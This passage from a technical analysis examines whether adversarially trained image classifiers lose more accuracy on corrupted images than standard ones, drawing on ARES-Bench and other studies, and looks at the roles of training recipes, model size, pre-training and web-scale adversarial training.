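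The matching networks in the table raise the same problem as ResNet-152 did for ConvNeXt-L. ShuffleNet, SqueezeNet and MNASNet are small networks designed to save memory or computation, and they might handle corruption badly for that reason. Two standard ResNet-50s in the same collection are better matches. They used semi-supervised learning, in which only some of the training images have labels, and this lowered their clean accuracy without adversarial training. One learned to predict how an image had been rotated as an extra task, and has 60.92% accuracy on clean images and 26.38% on corrupted ones. The other learned to recognise altered copies of the same photograph, and has 61.62% and 33.85%.

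The ResNet-50 trained at 4/255 scores 6 points higher than the first of these and 1.5 points lower than the second. The second network probably gained some tolerance of corruption from learning to recognise altered copies, so it may be an unusually strong comparison. Even so, it shows that a ResNet-50 can reach these levels of clean and corruption accuracy together without adversarial training.

ConvNeXt-L's extra loss on corrupted images is also in line with the trend among standard models. In Taori and colleagues' results, clean accuracy rises by 8.6 points from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, and corruption accuracy rises by 12.8. From EfficientNet-B0 to B5, they rise by 6.6 and 16.4 points. In these families, each point of clean accuracy comes with about 1.5 to 2.5 points of corruption accuracy. At those rates, ConvNeXt-L's clean loss of 6.2 points would come with a corruption gap of 9 to 16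 points, and the actual gap is about 11.6.

By this standard, the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L has lost no more corruption accuracy than one would expect from a network that had become less accurate overall. The extra 5.4 points are therefore weak evidence that adversarial training specifically harms how ConvNeXt processes corrupted images.

### The standard Wide-ResNet-50

The largest gap between a standard model and its adversarially trained counterpart in ARES-Bench is 21.9 points, for Wide-ResNet-50. Much of this gap comes from the standard model, whose clean accuracy of 81.5% is suspiciously high compared with the other standard ResNets.

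Liu and colleagues do not name the weights they used, but the accuracy rules out the original ones. PyTorch's *torchvision.models.wide resnet50 2* gives 78.468% for the original weights, which were trained with "a simple training recipe". MMClassification's *Wide-ResNet*, a page from an open-source image classification toolbox, lists them next to an 81.45% version from timm, a widely used library of image models.

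The timm weights are the closest documented match to 81.5%. Hugging Face's *wide_resnet50_2.racm_in1k*, the download page for timm's Wide-ResNet-50, links to *ResNet strikes back*, a 2021 paper on improved training recipes for ResNets. Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.ra_in1k* describes a timm recipe that uses RandAugment and a running average of the weights. Liu and colleagues may instead have used PyTorch's newer weights, which are now its default. In either case, their standard Wide-ResNet-50 was not trained with the simple recipe.

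The other standard ResNets apparently did. Their clean accuracies are all within 0.3 points of those that Taori and colleagues measured for PyTorch's original weights. A training recipe can easily produce a difference of this size without any change to the network. MMClassification lists three ResNet-50s trained with recipes from *ResNet strikes back*, with clean accuracies from 78.30% to 80.12%, compared with 76.13% for the original.

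Results from Taori and colleagues allow an estimate of the gap with the original weights. In their test, the original Wide-ResNet-50 gets 46.23% accuracy on corrupted images, just above ResNet-101 (46.06%) and below ResNet-152 (47.81%). ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 score 29.6 and 30.7 on corruptions in ARES-Bench, so the original Wide-ResNet-50 would probably score a little under 30 there.

| Standard Wide-ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Corruption score | Gap in score | Gap in accuracy | Loss of clean accuracy |
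|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As used in ARES-Bench | 81.5% | 40.4 | 21.9 | about 17 | 11.4 |
| Original PyTorch weights | 78.5% | about 30 (estimate) | about 11 | about 9 | 8.4 |

Changing the standard model halves the gap in corruption accuracy. The remaining gap is about the same as the loss of clean accuracy, so there is no longer an extra loss on corrupted images. With the original weights, Wide-ResNet-50 behaves much like the other ResNets.

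The 21.9-point gap still matters to someone who downloads both networks and wants the more accurate one. But about half of it comes from the standard model's better training recipe, so that half should not count as an effect of adversarial perturbations.

### Matching the recipes

The original weights are not quite a fair comparison for the adversarially trained Wide-ResNet-50, which has the better training recipe. Liu and colleagues appear to have trained their robust ResNets with RandAugment and Mixup, as they did their transformers. Salman and colleagues used a simpler recipe, so their robust Wide-ResNet-50 is a closer match for the original weights. Its corruption score in ARES-Bench is 19.5, about 10 points below the estimate for the standard network, or roughly 8 points in accuracy.

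The ResNet-50 pair has a similar mismatch, since the robust version appears to have been trained with Mixup and the standard version with only the simple recipe. Taori and colleagues measured a corruption accuracy of 48.20% for a standard ResNet-50 trained with Mixup and 41.59% for the ordinary one. If that gain carried over to ARES-Bench, the gap would grow from about 6 points to about 13. Some of the gain may come from other differences in how the Mixup network was trained, so 13 points is a rough upper estimate.

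The richer recipe helped the robust ResNet-50 much less than the standard one. Liu and colleagues' robust version scores less than half a point higher than those from Salman's group and MadryLab, which were trained with simpler recipes. The size of the gap between standard and robust networks therefore depends on which recipe they share. Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50s, both trained with a simple recipe, differ by 7.2 points of corruption accuracy at a radius of 4/255. The gap would probably be larger if both networks were trained with strong augmentation.

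The standard and adversarially trained models have more similar training recipes in the ConvNeXt and Swin pairs than in the ResNet pairs. Liu and colleagues based their adversarial training settings for both families on the published Swin recipe, and most of the techniques they added were already part of standard training for ConvNeXt and Swin. The 14.7-point gap for ConvNeXt-L is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much accuracy adversarial training loses under a modern recipe, even though Liu and colleagues did not train the standard network themselves.

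Identical settings can be unfair too, because the best recipe for one kind of training may be poor for the other. Weight decay, which limits overfitting by keeping a network's weights small, is one example. When Liu and colleagues raised it from 0 to 0.1 in adversarial training of Swin-S, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 55.4% to 53.7%. They left it out of their final recipe for this reason, although standard training of transformers normally includes it. Tang and colleagues' aligned settings are another example, since they seem to have suited ViTs badly.

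The comparison also depends on training length. Training both networks for the same number of epochs gives them the same number of images, but adversarial training with a three-step attack takes about four times as much compute. Giving the standard network the same compute could widen the gap if it still benefits from longer training.

A better test would tune standard and adversarial training separately, with the same data, the same choice of augmentation methods and the same number of trial runs for each. None of the ImageNet comparisons with ordinary adversarial training at 4/255 does this. The closest evidence for ResNets is the 7.2-point gap in Salman and colleagues' series. For newer architectures, it is the gaps of about 5 to 12 points of corruption accuracy in the ConvNeXt and Swin pairs.

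## Whether larger models close the gap

Larger adversarially trained networks are more accurate on corrupted images than smaller ones, but the same is usually true of standard networks, so size closes the gap only if adversarially trained networks gain more accuracy from it. In ConvNeXt, both kinds of network gain about the same amount. In Swin and XCiT, the adversarially trained networks seem to gain slightly more, but they are still well behind at the largest sizes available for both kinds.

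### Corruption scores of larger robust networks

Among the networks that Liu and colleagues adversarially trained at 4/255, the corruption score rises from 15.3 for ResNet-50 (24 million parameters) to 43.4 for Swin-L (187 million parameters). This corresponds to a gain of about 22 points in corruption accuracy.

Nearly half of the 28.1-point gain from ResNet-50 to Swin-L comes from changing the model family at roughly the same size. Going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 raises the score by 9.1 points, to 24.4. Switching from ResNet-152 to Swin-S, which has slightly fewer parameters, adds 12.7 points, and going from Swin-S to Swin-L adds another 6.3.

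*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) points out that the model families also differ in training recipe, so the 12.7 points can't all be attributed to Swin's architecture.

Within each family, the adversarially trained networks improve with every increase in size. From the smallest model to the largest, the gain is 4.2 points for ConvNeXt (to 40.7 for ConvNeXt-L), 3.5 for XCiT and 8.8 for ViT, which has only two sizes. In the ResNets, extra depth helps more than extra width. ResNet-101 scores 20.6 with 42 million parameters, compared with 18.5 for the double-width ResNet-50, which has 66 million.

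Adversarial robustness improves as well. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 rises from 55.6% for Swin-S to 62.3% for Swin-L, and from 34.1% for ResNet-50 to 46.7% for ResNet-152. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the greater capacity of larger networks. This is plausible, because a robust network has to correctly classify every image in a region around each training image, which is harder to learn than classifying the training image alone.

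Standard networks also benefit from size. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits a line to the failure rates of networks ranging from ResNet-50 to DINOv2-G, a very large self-supervised vision transformer. The failure rate, averaged over six tests including ImageNet-C, falls by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Some of that drop is probably due to training data, since the largest networks also learned from far more images. Even so, a robust network has to improve considerably with size to keep up with standard networks.

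### The gap at each size

The table compares each adversarially trained network in ARES-Bench with a standard network of the same family and nominal size, trained on ImageNet alone. It leaves out the wide ResNet-50, whose standard version had a much better training recipe than the other standard ResNets.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Standard score | Robust score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
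| ResNet-50 | 24 | 23.3 | 15.3 | 8.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 42 | 29.6 | 20.6 | 9.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 57 | 30.7 | 24.4 | 6.3 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 48 | 50.5 | 36.5 | 14.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84 | 53.2 | 38.8 | 14.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 189 | 55.4 | 40.7 | 14.7 |
| XCiT-S | 45 | 50.1 | 28.5 | 21.6 |
| XCiT-M | 80 | 50.5 | 30.2 | 20.3 |
| XCiT-L | 180 | 50.2 | 32.0 | 18.2 |
| Swin-S | 47 | 45.1 | 37.1 | 8.0 |
| Swin-B | 84 | 45.6 | 39.3 | 6.3 |
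| Swin-L | 187 | – | 43.4 | – |
| ViT-S | 21 | 32.0 | 27.8 | 4.2 |
| ViT-B | 83 | 34.3 | 36.6 | −2.3 |

ConvNeXt gives the clearest evidence that size does not close the gap. From S to L, the number of parameters roughly quadruples, the standard network's score rises by 4.9 points and the robust network's by 4.2. The gap stays at about 14 points, or 11 in corruption accuracy. Relative to the standard network's errors, the gap grows, with the robust network's mCE 28% higher than the standard network's at size S and 33% higher at size L.

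In XCiT, the gap shrinks by 3.4 points, but only because the standard networks stop improving, with scores within half a point of each other at all three sizes. Swin follows the same pattern. From S to B, its standard score rises by 0.5 points and its robust score by 2.2. In these families, standard training on ImageNet alone may gain little more from a larger network, while adversarial training still benefits.

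As ResNets get larger, the gap grows by one point and then shrinks by 2.7, with no steady trend. The gap reverses as ViTs get larger, but the standard ViT-B is a weak baseline.

In every family, adversarial training reduces clean accuracy less in larger networks. For example, the difference between the standard and the robust network shrinks from 9.8 points to 5.8 in the ResNets and from 7.1 to 6.2 in ConvNeXt. In ConvNeXt, however, the gap on corrupted images does not narrow with size.

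Another way to judge the effect of size is to compare large robust networks with small standard ones. The robust ResNet-152 scores 1.1 points more than the standard ResNet-50, so in that family a robust network needs a bit more than twice the parameters to match a standard one. The robust Swin-L is 1.7 points behind the standard Swin-S, which is a quarter of its size, and the robust ConvNeXt-L is 9.8 points behind the standard ConvNeXt-S. At ConvNeXt's rate of improvement, about 2 points per doubling, a robust network would need more than 4 billion parameters to match a standard network with 48 million. Such a long extrapolation is only a rough guide.

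Swin-L has the highest robust score, so it would be the most useful model to add to the comparison, but ARES-Bench has no Swin-L with standard training on ImageNet alone, only one pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. For the gap to stay at Swin-B's 6.3 points, a standard Swin-L would have to score 49.7, which is 4.1 points more than the standard Swin-B. ConvNeXt gained only 2.2 points from B to L, so the Swin gap might well be smaller at size L, perhaps 3 or 4 points.

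### A second set of measurements

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) tested 326 public ImageNet models, including several large adversarially trained ones. They report corruption accuracy divided by clean accuracy, so multiplying this ratio by the published clean accuracy gives the corruption accuracy. Both figures have only two decimal places, so a gap calculated this way can be off by up to about 1.5 points.

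Their collection includes adversarially trained ConvNeXts from Singh and colleagues at four sizes, one of them smaller than any ConvNeXt in ARES-Bench.

| ConvNeXt | Parameters (millions) | Standard corruption accuracy | Robust corruption accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 29 | 54% | 44% | 10 |
| S | 50 | 57% | 45% | 12 |
| B | 89 | 59% | 49% | 10 |
| L | 198 | 60% | 51% | 10 |

The gap is again flat, apart from a bump at size S that rounding could explain. The robust ConvNeXt-B and ConvNeXt-L from Liu and colleagues are also about 10 points behind in this test. Two groups trained these robust networks and two groups tested them, and the gap does not close in either set of results as ConvNeXt grows nearly sevenfold.

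Width makes no difference in the ResNets either. The ordinary and double-width ResNet-50s from Salman and colleagues both score about 7 points below their standard versions. This comparison is fairer than the one in ARES-Bench because the standard wide network's clean accuracy of 78% matches that of the original weights, which were trained with the simple recipe.

Results from Hesse and colleagues also support the finding that standard XCiTs stop improving as they get larger. At all three sizes, the standard network has about 83% clean accuracy and keeps 74% of that accuracy on corrupted images.

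The results for Swin are less consistent. Both studies use Liu and colleagues' robust Swin-B, but its gap in corruption accuracy is about 5 points in ARES-Bench and between 9 and 10 in Hesse and colleagues' results. Most of the discrepancy comes from the standard Swin-B, which does better in the newer study, possibly because the two groups used different public weights or processed the images differently. The gap narrows by about 1.3 points from Swin-S to Swin-B in ARES-Bench, which is less than the discrepancy between the studies. In the newer results, Swin-B's gap is also about the same as ConvNeXt-B's, so Swin's apparent advantage in ARES-Bench may depend on the choice of standard network.

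For ViTs, the choice of baseline can easily look like an effect of size. Hesse and colleagues find that Singh's robust ViT-S is about 11 points behind a standard DeiT-S, which has the same basic architecture and a strong training recipe. The gap almost disappears when they compare the robust ViT-B with an ordinary standard ViT-B, but the robust ViT-B is about 8 points behind the standard DeiT-B in their collection. With DeiT as the baseline at both sizes, the gap shrinks by only 2 or 3 points, which rounding alone could produce.

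Across eleven pairs of networks, the standard ones keep an average of 66% of their clean accuracy on corrupted images and the adversarially trained ones keep 62%. Hesse and colleagues do not find this difference statistically significant. However, their ratio leaves out the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training, which averages 8 points. The adversarially trained networks' accuracy on corrupted images is nearly 9 points lower on average, and the difference is negligible only for the ViT-B pair.

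### How far the trends can be trusted

Each trend in ARES-Bench comes from two or three networks, each trained only once. The three robust ResNet-50s differ by at most 0.4 points. If other architectures vary about as much between runs, ConvNeXt's 0.7-point widening could easily be chance, while XCiT's 3.4-point narrowing probably is not. Swin's 1.7-point change is harder to judge because nobody has measured how much repeated runs of Swin differ.

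The training recipe may also suit some model sizes better than others. Liu and colleagues tested most of their training techniques on Swin-S, then used the resulting settings for larger networks and other model families. Larger networks often need different settings, so tuning Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L separately might have raised their scores.

The robust ResNets appear to have been trained with stronger data augmentation than the standard ones. Deeper networks can overfit more easily, so they may benefit more from augmentation. If they do, part of the narrowing of the gap at ResNet-152 would come from the augmentation.

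The gap narrows most for XCiT, but the XCiT pairs are also the most poorly matched. The robust XCiTs come from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) and are probably only half as deep as the standard ones. The standard XCiT recipe uses Mixup, CutMix (which pastes part of one image into another), RandAugment and random erasing. Debenedetti and colleagues found that this combination lowered adversarial accuracy, and kept only flips, random crops and colour changes. Random erasing on its own did no harm, but they left it out to keep the recipe simple. They also raised the perturbation radius gradually at the start of training and used stronger weight decay.

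Strong augmentation usually helps on corrupted images, so both the shallower networks and the lighter recipe probably make the XCiT gap look too large. Both differences affect all three model sizes, so the trend is somewhat more reliable than the size of the gap. Even if the trend is accurate, the gap shrinks by only 3.4 points for each fourfold increase in parameters. At that rate, closing the remaining 18.2 points would take more than 100 billion parameters, while the largest robust network in either study has fewer than 200 million.

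## Whether better recipes, pre-training and more data close the gap

Better training recipes have raised adversarial accuracy on ImageNet by 7 to 14 points for networks of a fixed size. They have probably also narrowed the gap in accuracy on corrupted images, mainly by making robust networks more accurate on all images. But standard networks already use most of the same techniques, and they also benefit greatly from pre-training on extra data. Adversarially trained networks have so far gained little from ordinary pre-training, so they trail the best standard networks by more than they do when both are trained on ImageNet alone.

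### Recipes that raise adversarial accuracy

Liu and colleagues measured what each part of their recipe contributes by adversarially training Swin-S several times, adding one technique at a time. One of them, Mixup, blends two images and their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)\,x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)\,y_j$$

Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability, here 10%, from the correct category to the others, which discourages overconfident predictions. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's weights, $\tilde{w}_t = \beta\,\tilde{w}_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,w_t$, and uses the average for testing. With the $\beta = 0.9998$ used here, the average covers roughly the last 5,000 training steps.

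| Recipe for Swin-S (each row adds to the one above) | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None of these techniques | 73.9% | 48.7% |
| RandAugment | 74.5% | 49.7% |
| Mixup | 76.4% | 54.9% |
| Label smoothing | 76.9% | 55.4% |
| Weight averaging | 76.6% | 55.6% |

Mixup accounts for 5.2 of the 6.9 points. The team tested on 1,000 images, so the last two steps amount to five and two images, too few to show that either technique helps. Singh and colleagues, testing on 5,000 images, found almost no effect from either. Removing label smoothing from one of their ConvNeXts lowered its adversarial accuracy from 47.5% to 47.4%.

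Liu and colleagues think augmentation helps because adversarial training easily overfits to particular attack patterns, and more varied images make that harder.

Singh and colleagues started adversarial training from a network that had already finished standard training on ImageNet, rather than from random weights. The table shows two small networks, both with a convolutional stem.

| Training scheme (each row adds to the one above) | ConvNeXt-T, clean | ConvNeXt-T, adversarial | ViT-S, clean | ViT-S, adversarial |
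|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, random crops only, 50 epochs | 64.2% | 37.6% | 62.8% | 34.4% |
| Start from a trained standard network | 69.1% | 42.2% | 71.2% | 44.3% |
| Heavy augmentation | 69.1% | 47.5% | 69.9% | 44.0% |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 72.7% | 49.5% | 72.5% | 48.1% |

A trained network already has a low loss on clean images, which helps early in adversarial training, when runs can fail completely. Starting from a trained network also makes heavy augmentation usable. The team's attempt to train a ConvNeXt with heavy augmentation from random weights failed.

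This may explain why Debenedetti and colleagues, who trained from random weights, found that heavy augmentation lowers adversarial accuracy. But heavy augmentation doesn't help every network equally. ViT-S gained nothing from it in 50 epochs and improved only with longer training.

Starting adversarial training from a trained standard network also saves computation. An ordinary ConvNeXt-T trained this way reached 46.5% adversarial accuracy after processing each training image 150 times, counting the attack steps. The ConvNeXt-T from Debenedetti and colleagues needed 220 passes to reach 44.4%. These counts exclude the computation for the standard training, but trained standard networks are free to download.

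Using a stronger attack in training matters less. Training with a two-step attack instead of a one-step one raised the 50-epoch ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem from 46.4% to 47.5%. A third step added 0.7 points to the 300-epoch version.

The convolutional stem changes the network rather than its training. After 300 epochs, it raises adversarial accuracy by 0.9 points for ConvNeXt-T and 4.1 points for ViT-S. Its effect is much larger under L2 attacks, which these networks were not trained against. At an L2 radius of 2, ConvNeXt-T's accuracy rises from 38.0% with the ordinary patch stem to 48.4% with the convolutional stem.

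In the ConvNeXt-T with a patch stem, heavy augmentation raised accuracy under L-infinity attacks from 41.6% to 46.5% but lowered accuracy under L2 attacks from 42.4% to 38.1%. Because a recipe that helps against one kind of small perturbation can hurt against another, higher adversarial accuracy doesn't guarantee better results on fog or blur.

### Whether corruption accuracy followed

Across the 19 adversarially trained networks in ARES-Bench, adversarial accuracy and corruption score rise together, with a correlation of about 0.96. Most of the variation comes from architecture and size, which affect both, so the correlation does not show that a recipe that improves one also improves the other. Two architectures in the benchmark have several robust versions trained with different recipes, and within those architectures the correlation disappears.

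| Network | Recipe | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Corruption score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Simple, from MadryLab | 62.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Augmented, from ARES-Bench | 66.1% | 34.1% | 15.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Simple, from Salman's group | 64.2% | 36.9% | 14.9 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | Augmented, from ARES-Bench | 70.1% | 39.3% | 18.5 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | Simple, from Salman's group | 68.8% | 41.7% | 19.5 |

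The three ResNet-50s differ by 6 points in adversarial accuracy and by only 0.4 in corruption score. The difference in adversarial accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance in the sample of 1,000 test images, because the networks from MadryLab and Salman's group are almost as far apart on RobustBench's larger test (29.2% and 35.0%).

However, the ResNet results don't show what happened in newer architectures. The augmented recipe gave ResNets lower adversarial accuracy than Salman's simple one, while most of the same techniques clearly helped Swin-S. Liu and colleagues considered some of the techniques unsuitable for ResNets. They report no corruption scores for the different versions of Swin-S, so the effect of Mixup on its corruption accuracy is unknown.

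Heavier augmentation may help, judging by two robust transformers in ARES-Bench. ViT-B, trained with heavy augmentation, and XCiT-L, trained with only light augmentation, have nearly the same adversarial accuracy (49.7% and 49.6%). XCiT-L is larger and has 1.7 points more clean accuracy, yet its corruption score is 4.6 points lower. The two architectures also differ, so augmentation may explain only part of the 4.6 points.

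Gains in clean accuracy are a stronger reason to think that better recipes have narrowed the gap. The standard ConvNeXt-T has 80.9% clean accuracy. The robust version is 16.7 points lower with Singh and colleagues' simplest training scheme and 8.2 points lower with their full scheme. Lower clean accuracy accounts for much of the corruption gap in most network families, so halving the clean accuracy loss should also help on corrupted images.

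In Hesse and colleagues' tests, the group's robust ConvNeXt-T gets about 44% of corrupted images right, which is about 61% of its clean accuracy. A standard ConvNeXt-T gets 54%. If a network trained with the simplest scheme kept the same share of its clean accuracy, a rough estimate of its corruption accuracy would be 39%, or 15 points behind the standard one instead of 10. The true figure might be lower, because less accurate networks tend to keep a smaller share.

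Standard ConvNeXts already used most of these techniques, so the better recipes have mostly helped robust networks catch up in training technique, and further gains of this kind will be harder to find. With the better recipes, the robust ConvNeXt-B and ConvNeXt-L networks from both research groups trail their standard versions by about 10 points of corruption accuracy.

Modern training also seems to reduce the accuracy lost at a larger radius. Singh and colleagues trained their finished 4/255 networks for another 25 epochs at 8/255, and ConvNeXt-T's clean accuracy fell by about 4 points, to 68.6%. Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50s, which were trained from scratch at each radius, lost 9.3 points over the same increase. If corruption accuracy follows clean accuracy here as well, it may fall less steeply at larger radii in a well-trained ConvNeXt than it did in the ResNet-50 series.

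The gain from testing on larger images probably doesn't carry over to ImageNet-C. Using test images 256 pixels wide instead of 224 raised ConvNeXt-B's clean accuracy from 75.9% to 76.9% and its adversarial accuracy from 56.1% to 57.3%. Those larger images contain more detail because they come from full-size photographs, but the ImageNet-C files are only 224 pixels wide, and enlarging them adds no detail.

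### Starting from networks trained on more data

A network that has learned from more images might be an even better starting point than a standard network trained on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues tested this with three kinds of pre-training: supervised training on the labelled images of ImageNet-21K; SimMIM, a self-supervised method similar to MAE; and CLIP, which trains an image network and a text network to match pictures with their captions. They kept only CLIP's image network.

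| Network | Starting weights | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | Random | 76.6% | 57.3% |
| Swin-B | ImageNet-21K | 77.5% | 57.4% |
| Swin-B | SimMIM | 77.2% | 55.9% |
| ViT-B | Random | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ViT-B | CLIP | 69.0% | 42.8% |

Pre-training on ImageNet-21K sped up adversarial training considerably. After 100 epochs, the pre-trained network was about as robust as one trained from random weights for the full 300. But the two networks' final results were nearly the same. The pre-trained network's clean accuracy fell at the start of adversarial training and recovered only partly, which the team attributes to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier.

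Singh and colleagues also found no benefit from replacing their ImageNet starting weights with ImageNet-21K ones. Adversarial accuracy rose by 0.2 points for a ConvNeXt-T trained for 50 epochs, but fell by 0.3 points for one trained for 300 epochs and by 0.4 points for a ViT-B.

So it seems that starting from trained weights helps by making optimisation easier, and that most of the knowledge from the extra images is lost during adversarial training. This also fits the SimMIM results, since an easier start helps less when training lasts 300 epochs and uses a recipe that already works from random weights.

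CLIP's result is worse than no pre-training. Liu and colleagues suggest that its image network learned to work with text and has to rebuild its features once separated from the text network. Another possible cause is the learning rate. They changed only the starting weights, and a rate that suits random weights may be too high for a pre-trained network and destroy useful features early in training. The drop of 6.9 points is therefore evidence about this way of using CLIP, and a gentler schedule might do better.

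Neither group reports corruption accuracy for these runs, but the clean accuracies suggest a small effect. Among the robust Swins and ConvNeXts in ARES-Bench, corruption score rises by about 2 points for each extra point of clean accuracy. The Swin-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21K gained 0.9 points of clean accuracy, so its corruption score might be about 2 points higher. The same pre-training raises the corruption score of a standard Swin-B by 10.8 points, from 45.6 to 56.4.

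### The gap to pre-trained standard networks

The corruption gap is much larger when the standard network is pre-trained, because standard networks benefit so much from pre-training. The table compares the robust networks in ARES-Bench with standard networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K.

| Network | Robust score | Score of pre-trained standard network | Gap | Gap to standard network trained on ImageNet alone |
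|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-S | 36.5 | 56.3 | 19.8 | 14.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 38.8 | 59.6 | 20.8 | 14.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 40.7 | 63.7 | 23.0 | 14.7 |
| Swin-S | 37.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 | 8.0 |
| Swin-B | 39.3 | 56.4 | 17.1 | 6.3 |
| Swin-L | 43.4 | 61.3 | 17.9 | – |

These gaps in corruption accuracy range from about 11 points for Swin-S to 18 for ConvNeXt-L, and they grow with size in both families. Among Swin networks trained on ImageNet alone, the gap instead shrank slightly from S to B. The extra images help large networks most. Pre-training raises the score of a standard ConvNeXt-S by 5.8 points and a standard ConvNeXt-L by 8.3. In the ViTs, which overfit most on ImageNet alone, it adds 15.1 points at size S and 29.9 at size L.

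These gaps matter to someone choosing a network, but most of the robust networks probably never saw the additional images.

Swin-L may be an exception. Liu and colleagues write that ImageNet-21K weights let them reach record adversarial accuracy with larger networks and an acceptable amount of computation, so some of their largest robust networks may have started from those weights. If Swin-L did, its 17.9-point gap would be between two networks trained on the same images.

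Part of the larger gap again comes from clean accuracy. The pre-trained ConvNeXt-L has a clean accuracy of 86.6% and a corruption accuracy of about 71%. The robust one has 78.1% and 53%. The effect of raising the robust network's clean accuracy to 86.6% depends heavily on how corruption accuracy would respond:

- If the robust network kept the same share of its clean accuracy as now, 68%, it would get about 59% on corrupted images and still be 12 points behind.
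- If it followed the trend among robust ConvNeXts and Swins, where a point of clean accuracy comes with about 1.7 points of corruption accuracy, it would get about 67% and be only 4 points behind.

The second estimate extends a trend measured over 2 or 3 points of clean accuracy to a change of 8.5 points, so it could easily be wrong. But it suggests that the gap could become small if adversarial training stopped lowering clean accuracy. On ImageNet, adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy, even with better recipes or ordinary pre-training.

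### Corruption results of current standard models

Stronger standard networks than those in ARES-Bench are now available. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* covers 36 newer and older models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. None had adversarial training in the sense used here. The perturbations include colour changes, objects on new backgrounds, shapes laid over the image and all 19 ImageNet-C corruptions.

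The study measures failure instead of accuracy. A model's failure rate is the share of the images it classifies correctly when clean but wrongly after the change. Where the clean originals aren't available, the study estimates the rate from the relative drop in accuracy:

$$\text{failure} \approx \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{altered}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

Under either definition, subtracting the failure rate from 100% gives a minimum for the share of clean accuracy that a model keeps, which allows a rough comparison with the robust networks. This estimate is about 3 points too low on average, because it misses images that a model gets right only after the change. The averages below are over the five severities.

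| Standard model | Training images | Average failure on ImageNet-C | Mildest severity | Strongest severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiTv2-B | 1.2 million | 19.6% | 7.7% | 36.2% |
| BEiTv2-B, with ImageNet-21K | 14 million | 16.8% | 6.6% | 31.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L, MetaCLIP data | 400 million | 28.9% | 10.4% | 51.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L, larger MetaCLIP data | 2.5 billion | 24.9% | 8.5% | 45.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L, quality-filtered data | 2 billion | 22.0% | 6.7% | 41.6% |
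| CLIP EVA02-L | 2 billion | 15.4% | 5.4% | 29.6% |

BEiTv2 is a vision transformer that first learns to predict hidden parts of images. The CLIP models were not trained on ImageNet's labels. They classify an image by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a [category name]".

EVA02-L keeps at least 85% of its clean accuracy on average, and at least 70% at the strongest severity. Swin-L, the best adversarially trained network in ARES-Bench, keeps about 70% averaged over all severities. So EVA02-L loses no larger a share of its accuracy at the strongest severity than Swin-L loses on average. The two tests use slightly different sets of corruptions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

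The number of training images explains only part of these results. Six times as much MetaCLIP data lowered the failure rate by 4 points. The quality-filtered collection did better still with fewer images. Across all 36 models and all six types of alteration, failure falls by 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in data. Larger models usually train on more data, however, and when the study separates the two influences, the effect of data nearly vanishes:

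$$\text{failure} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

This formula probably understates the value of data. It pools models with very different architectures and training methods, and large differences in data quality can hide the effect of quantity. Failure fell in both cases in the table where the same kind of model was trained on more images. More importantly for adversarial training, standard models can become much more tolerant of corruption without any perturbed images, through a combination of size, good data and better training methods.

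### Adversarial training on web-scale data

Robust networks could also learn from web-scale data through adversarial pre-training. AdvXL is a family of robust vision transformers built on this idea. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) describes its two training stages. First, the image network learns to match perturbed web images with their captions, while CLIP's text network stays fixed. Then it continues with ordinary adversarial training on ImageNet at 4/255.

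This reverses the order in the CLIP experiment with ViT-B, where the network first learned fragile features from a large dataset and was then trained to be robust using ImageNet alone. In AdvXL, the network learns robust features directly from the large dataset, so later training has less to change.

Malik and colleagues compared several robust image networks by using LLaVA to connect each one to a language model, then training the combination to describe images and answer questions about them. They scored the descriptions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people. In the table, "attacked" refers to their strongest attack, at a radius of 8/255. FARE is a version of CLIP adversarially trained on ImageNet while keeping its features close to the original ones. H and G stand for huge and giant.

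| Image network | Adversarial training | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L | None | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE, ViT-L | On ImageNet, after CLIP | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B | On ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-H | Web-scale, then ImageNet | 82.9 | 32.9 | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| AdvXL-G | Web-scale, then ImageNet | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
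| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web-scale only | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

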